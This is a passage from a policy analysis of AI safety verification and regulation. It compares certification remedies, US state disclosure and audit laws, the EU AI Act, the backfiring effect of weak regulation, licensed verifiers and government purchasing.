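In its letter to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and recommends that banks examine an assessor's independence and never let a certificate replace their own judgement. It also warns that relying on a few assessors could become "a source of correlated false confidence". This would happen if hundreds of companies relied on AIUC and its tests missed the same weakness in all their agents.

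### Comparing the remedies

Proposals for dealing with these conflicts range from better information for buyers to compulsory insurance.

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the scope and detailed results | Buyers can see which agent passed which tests | Few buyers can judge the tests |
| Split AIUC's jobs between organisations | The insurer and the author of the standard no longer profit from each certificate | The company still pays the certifier |
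| License the certifiers | A government can remove a careless one | Companies may still choose the most lenient licence holder |
| Assign and pay auditors centrally | An auditor gains nothing by pleasing the company | Someone has to run the fund and repeat some of the tests |
| Require companies to have insurance | An insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk | Insurers can't cover the largest losses |

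Better disclosure is the easiest place to start. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to read the results of the latest quarterly test. The certificate was supposed to spare buyers this work, which a large bank can do but a small clinic probably can't.

CSIS favours licensing, in which governments would approve independent verification organisations to check AI companies against auditable standards. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under most such plans, developers would still select and pay the organisation that certifies them. A licence sets a minimum level of competence, but certifiers who meet it could still attract customers by being easy to satisfy.

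AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk has money at stake. Making it compulsory would also stop safe companies from leaving the pool when premiums are too high. For ordinary business losses, this looks like a better answer to the payment problem than licensing, provided the insurer pays the claims itself. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer that will pay only $50 million has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $500 million or $500 billion.

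CSIS suggests that the government could cover losses beyond what insurers can bear. This would make more insurance available, but insurers have little reason to investigate the worst cases if they know the government will pay for them.

The Gujarat method has the best experimental evidence and doesn't depend on anyone filing a claim, so it could also work for misuse and large-scale harm. AIUC could adopt part of it without waiting for a law. AIUC already accredits several auditing firms, so it could assign one to each company at random, pay it from a common fund, and have a second firm repeat a random fifth of the audits. If an audit cost $30,000, the repeat audits would add an average of $6,000 to the cost of each certificate.

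That would make the auditors more independent of the companies they examine, but AIUC's own tests would still need an outside check. The AICPA or a group of insurers could pay another laboratory to retest a random sample of certified agents and publish how often its results differed from AIUC's. Insurers have the stronger motive, since they pay when a certified agent proves unsafe, and they already fund car crash tests for much the same reason.

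## What law and public purchasing change

A company that fails a voluntary audit or certification can usually keep the result private. A government can take that option away. It can require developers to disclose safety information, meet a minimum level of safety, or hire an auditor. It can also offer legal protection or public contracts to companies that pass an outside check. Some of these tools help a safe company stand out, while others make its rivals equally safe, which protects the public but removes the company's safety advantage.

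### Compulsory disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their tests for catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act will require the same frameworks and reports from 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

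In the earlier example, five developers had safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and publishing a score cost 25. Only the two safest published, and buyers valued each of the other three products at 30. If a law made all five publish, buyers would value the product that scored 50 at 50 and the one that scored 10 at 10. The two safest developers would gain only if customers switched to them from the others.

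That example assumes a single score that means the same thing for every developer, but the state laws do not create one. Each developer chooses its own tests and its own thresholds for danger, so two truthful reports may be hard to compare.

The reports also concern dangers that few customers pay to avoid. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The harm must result from a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A hospital therefore will not learn from these reports how often a model misses a diagnosis.

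A hospital also won't learn which developers have had accidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but the reports are confidential. The public will get only a yearly summary without names, starting in 2027. The hospital might read that four incidents occurred without learning whether its supplier was responsible for any of them.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 a foundational but limited regime and questions whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk.

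Disclosure laws make developers' promises more credible. When Anthropic dropped part of its safety framework in 2024, customers had to open a marked-up PDF to find out. Large developers must now publish any important change within 30 days and justify it. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

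Both states can also fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the earlier example, a six-week delay cost a developer $300 million. If its framework required that delay, the developer would save far more by ignoring the framework than it could lose in fines, even if it were certain to be caught. Bad publicity might still deter it. The fines also give developers a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break.

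### A minimum standard

The state laws require developers to have a plan and follow it, but do not set a required level of safety for models. The EU's AI Act comes closer to a minimum standard, because it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the largest risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also keep a model off the EU market and fine a developer just for refusing to provide information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

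The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, that is $1.2 billion. If the chance of the full fine was above 25%, the developer would lose money on average by skipping a delay that would cost $300 million.

In the worked example, a minimum standard that bans the unsafe product forces its maker to spend another 35 per sale or leave the market. The safe firm can then charge enough to cover its costs of 85, even if buyers cannot tell the products apart. But as with universal audits, competition will remove any premium for being safe.

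A firm that wants to exceed the minimum faces the original problem again. If an improvement cost 5 and made the product worth 8 more to buyers, the firm would still lose money on it unless it could prove that the improvement was real.

### How a weak minimum can reduce safety

A minimum standard can even make products less safe if it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model one developer and one deployer who work on the same product in turn. The developer brings its safety up to a level β₀, and the deployer then raises it to a final level β₁. They share the revenue, with a fraction δ going to the developer. In the simplest version, their profits are

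$$U_{\text{developer}} = \delta\beta_1 - \beta_0^2, \qquad U_{\text{deployer}} = (1-\delta)\beta_1 - (\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

Revenue rises in proportion to final safety, but each company's costs rise with the square of what it contributes. It is therefore cheapest to divide the work equally. With an equal split of revenue, the formulas give these results:

| Rule | Safety after the developer's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
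|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Deployer must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A required safety level of 0.40 can reduce the safety of a product that would reach 0.50 without a rule. The developer knows that the deployer has to reach 0.40 whatever happens, so it can stop investing in safety and leave all the work to the deployer, who still makes a small profit and so stays in the market. The developer loses some revenue because of the lower safety, but saves more than that in costs.

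Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect in this example. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one increases safety unless it is so strict that one company drops out. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some weak standard backfires whenever both companies get part of the revenue. In a richer example with three deployers, a rule for deployers alone made two of the three products less safe and reduced the total safety of all three.

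Rules for both companies can make both better off. In the table, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. A simple promise would not achieve this, because the deployer moves last. Once the developer had reached 0.50, the deployer would earn more by stopping at 0.75, leaving the developer with less profit than it would have made without an agreement. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

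The backfiring depends on several assumptions in Laufer and colleagues' model. The developer invests after the revenue split is settled but before the deployer invests, and can rely on the deployer to obey the rule. The deployer has no rivals and no other developer to turn to. Tsoy does not find the effect in a model where deployers compete and bargain over fees after the developer invests. Laufer and colleagues also assume that safer products automatically bring in more revenue, which does not happen when buyers cannot see safety.

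The state laws and the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply mainly to developers, so they do not create the conditions under which Laufer and colleagues find that regulation backfires. Backfiring would be more of a concern if a government made hospitals responsible for the safety of AI tools but required nothing of the companies that trained the models.

### Compulsory audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, starting on 1 January 2028. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's original bill included a yearly audit, as Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes, but legislators dropped it when they brought the law closer to California's.

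The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, sets out how the audits will work:

1. The developer hires an auditor with experience in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's public documents. The developer can make it work on the premises and restrict note-taking.
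3. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describes any important deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

A developer that already follows its framework has little to fear from mandatory, published audits. Having an audit will no longer set it apart, but customers will be able to compare its report with its rivals'. A careless developer will have to either improve or publish an account of its failings, and it could have avoided both under a voluntary scheme.

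But the audit checks whether a developer followed the law and its own framework, and provides little evidence of how safe its models are. A developer that promises ten tests and runs nine may have a deviation in its report, while one that promises three and runs all three will have none. Customers who count deviations could therefore pick the less careful developer.

The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois forbids making the auditor's pay depend on the audit's findings, but a developer that dislikes its report can hire a different auditor the following year. SB 315 requires none of the changes that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest, such as assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central pool.

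New York may gain a more independent source of evidence. In November 2026 its governor launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The project has $55 million in donations and capital, so it should not need fees from the companies it examines. If it ran the same tests on every large developer's models and published the scores, buyers would learn more from those scores than from the companies' own reports.

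### What buyers can compare

The table shows what large developers have to publish under each law.

| Law | What developers publish | What goes only to officials | How easily buyers can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, changes to it with reasons, and a report on each new model | Incident reports and assessments of risk from the developer's internal use of its models | The topics match, but the tests do not |
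| New York, RAISE Act | The same, from 2027 | The same | The same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Reports on new models from 2027, then a framework and yearly audit report from 2028 | The same | Somewhat more easily, because audits answer a common set of questions |
| EU, AI Act | A summary of the data used to train each model | Documents and model access that the Commission requests | Hardly at all on safety |

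The EU has the strongest powers but gives buyers the least information for comparing suppliers. Its AI Office can commission independent evaluations that include access to source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Such an evaluation could reveal far more than a developer's own report, but it would help a hospital choose a supplier only if the Commission published the results.

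Illinois also requires the summaries of risk assessments in each model report to be machine-readable. Software could then collect every developer's summaries and show them side by side, although the developers' tests would still differ.

Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model, while Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a patchwork. The definitions are nearly the same, which helps buyers, and the main differences are in deadlines and audits. A bigger uncertainty is whether the laws will survive. The Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, and a December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to challenge state laws that they consider too burdensome. A developer deciding how much to spend preparing for an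 audit in 2028 has to consider that the requirement may be gone by then.

### Legal protection and licensed verifiers

A government can also reward safety by giving verified companies some protection from lawsuits. Suppose lawsuits cost a safe firm an average of 4 per sale and an unsafe one 20. If a reliable verifier approves only the safe firm, complete protection raises that firm's profit by up to 4 per sale, and the unsafe firm gets nothing. But if a careless verifier approves both, the unsafe firm gains 20, five times as much, so it has more reason to look for an easy verifier. If it finds one, its victims lose their compensation.

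A bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly would offer a milder form of protection. A developer with a suitable safety protocol could meet one requirement by agreeing to follow the safety rules in the EU's code of practice or by making an agreement with a federal agency. This would save a careful developer from proving the same thing twice, without taking away anyone's right to sue.

The most ambitious proposal comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In their "regulatory markets", the government would set the results it wanted, such as an acceptable accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete by finding better or cheaper methods. Tomei and colleagues explain that Clark and Hadfield want regulation that can adapt as AI changes. Private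 regulators might also be able to pay experts more than a government agency could.

Similarly, a 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injuries.

One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient verifier. Clark and Hadfield answer that the government would revoke the licence of a verifier that failed to achieve the required results. How well this works depends on how soon the failure is discovered. Suppose a verifier can earn an extra $3 million a year by being lenient, and its licence is worth $20 million in future profits. Leniency stops being profitable if the government has more than a 15% chance of discovering it each year. That seems achievable for chatbots that give bad advice every day. But if only a disaster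 would expose the verifier, and one happens on average every 50 years, the yearly chance is 2% and the expected loss is only $400,000 a year.

The government therefore has to check verifiers' work before anything goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. With those additions, licensing looks workable for failures that an inspector can reproduce, but it remains weak for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

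### Government as a buyer

Public agencies can encourage verification without any new law by refusing to buy unverified products. US federal agencies already set conditions for suppliers. Cloud services generally need a security authorisation under the FedRAMP programme, which uses accredited outside assessors. A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-22, directs agencies to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. An executive order in July 2025 added that the language models agencies buy should be truthful and politically neutral. These conditions mostly concern data protection and the quality of answers, much like the demands of private buyers.

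A government has more reason than a hospital to pay extra for safeguards that protect outsiders. It represents many of the people who would suffer from a cyberattack or an epidemic, and it would probably pay for much of the damage.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits in their tenders, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. They would also make frontier developers show that their insurance explicitly covers AI risks.

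Suppose a public contract would bring a developer $1.5 million in profit and requires an audit that costs $1 million. The developer will pay for the audit even if no private customer cares about it. It can then show the report to hospitals and banks at almost no extra cost, so the public contract has paid for information that private buyers can use. A less safe developer can either improve enough to bid or ignore the tender and keep selling to everyone else, so a purchasing rule is weaker than a law.

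An agency could instead give audited products a preference. If it treated an audited bid as 5% cheaper than it was, the audit would be worth up to $500,000 on a $10 million contract. The developer would have to win at least two such contracts to recover the cost of the audit. A preference is easier on small companies than a strict requirement, though an agency with a strict requirement could also help them by letting the winner complete its audit after the award.

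One agency may have little influence over the largest developers. The Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost was worth about 1% of half a year's revenue. Agencies would have more influence if they agreed on the same requirements, which would also spare developers from preparing a different audit for each tender. As the Pentagon dispute shows, a government may also use its purchasing power to remove safeguards.

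### Whether the minimum becomes the maximum

A common worry about safety laws is that companies will do only what the law requires. Current laws could encourage this in several ways. Developers can be fined for breaking the promises in their safety frameworks, so they have a reason to keep those promises modest, and they get no credit in a compliance audit for exceeding them. A developer could also advertise that it complies with every AI safety law, and customers might assume that nothing more was possible.

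However, a company can't easily show that it does more than its rivals if nobody has agreed on what to measure. Los Angeles diners responded to hygiene scores only once restaurants had a common card to display. American cars must meet federal safety standards, but manufacturers still redesigned them to do well in insurers' tougher crash tests. The legal minimum did not stop manufacturers from competing above it, because buyers could see a separate rating that measured safety beyond that minimum.

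AI safety law has no such rating yet. SB 53 and SB 315 encourage developers to disclose more than they must, but do not give buyers a standard way to recognise the developers that do. The worry is therefore reasonable under the current laws, but it is a stronger argument for adding a graded measure than for having no minimum.

As a first step, Illinois could ask every developer to fill in the same fields in the state's machine-readable summaries: the exact model version, the name of each test, who ran it, and the number of attempts and failures. Developers could still choose most of their own tests, but a buyer would see at once, for example, that one company had tried 12,000 prompts with an outside tester while another had tried 200 by itself.
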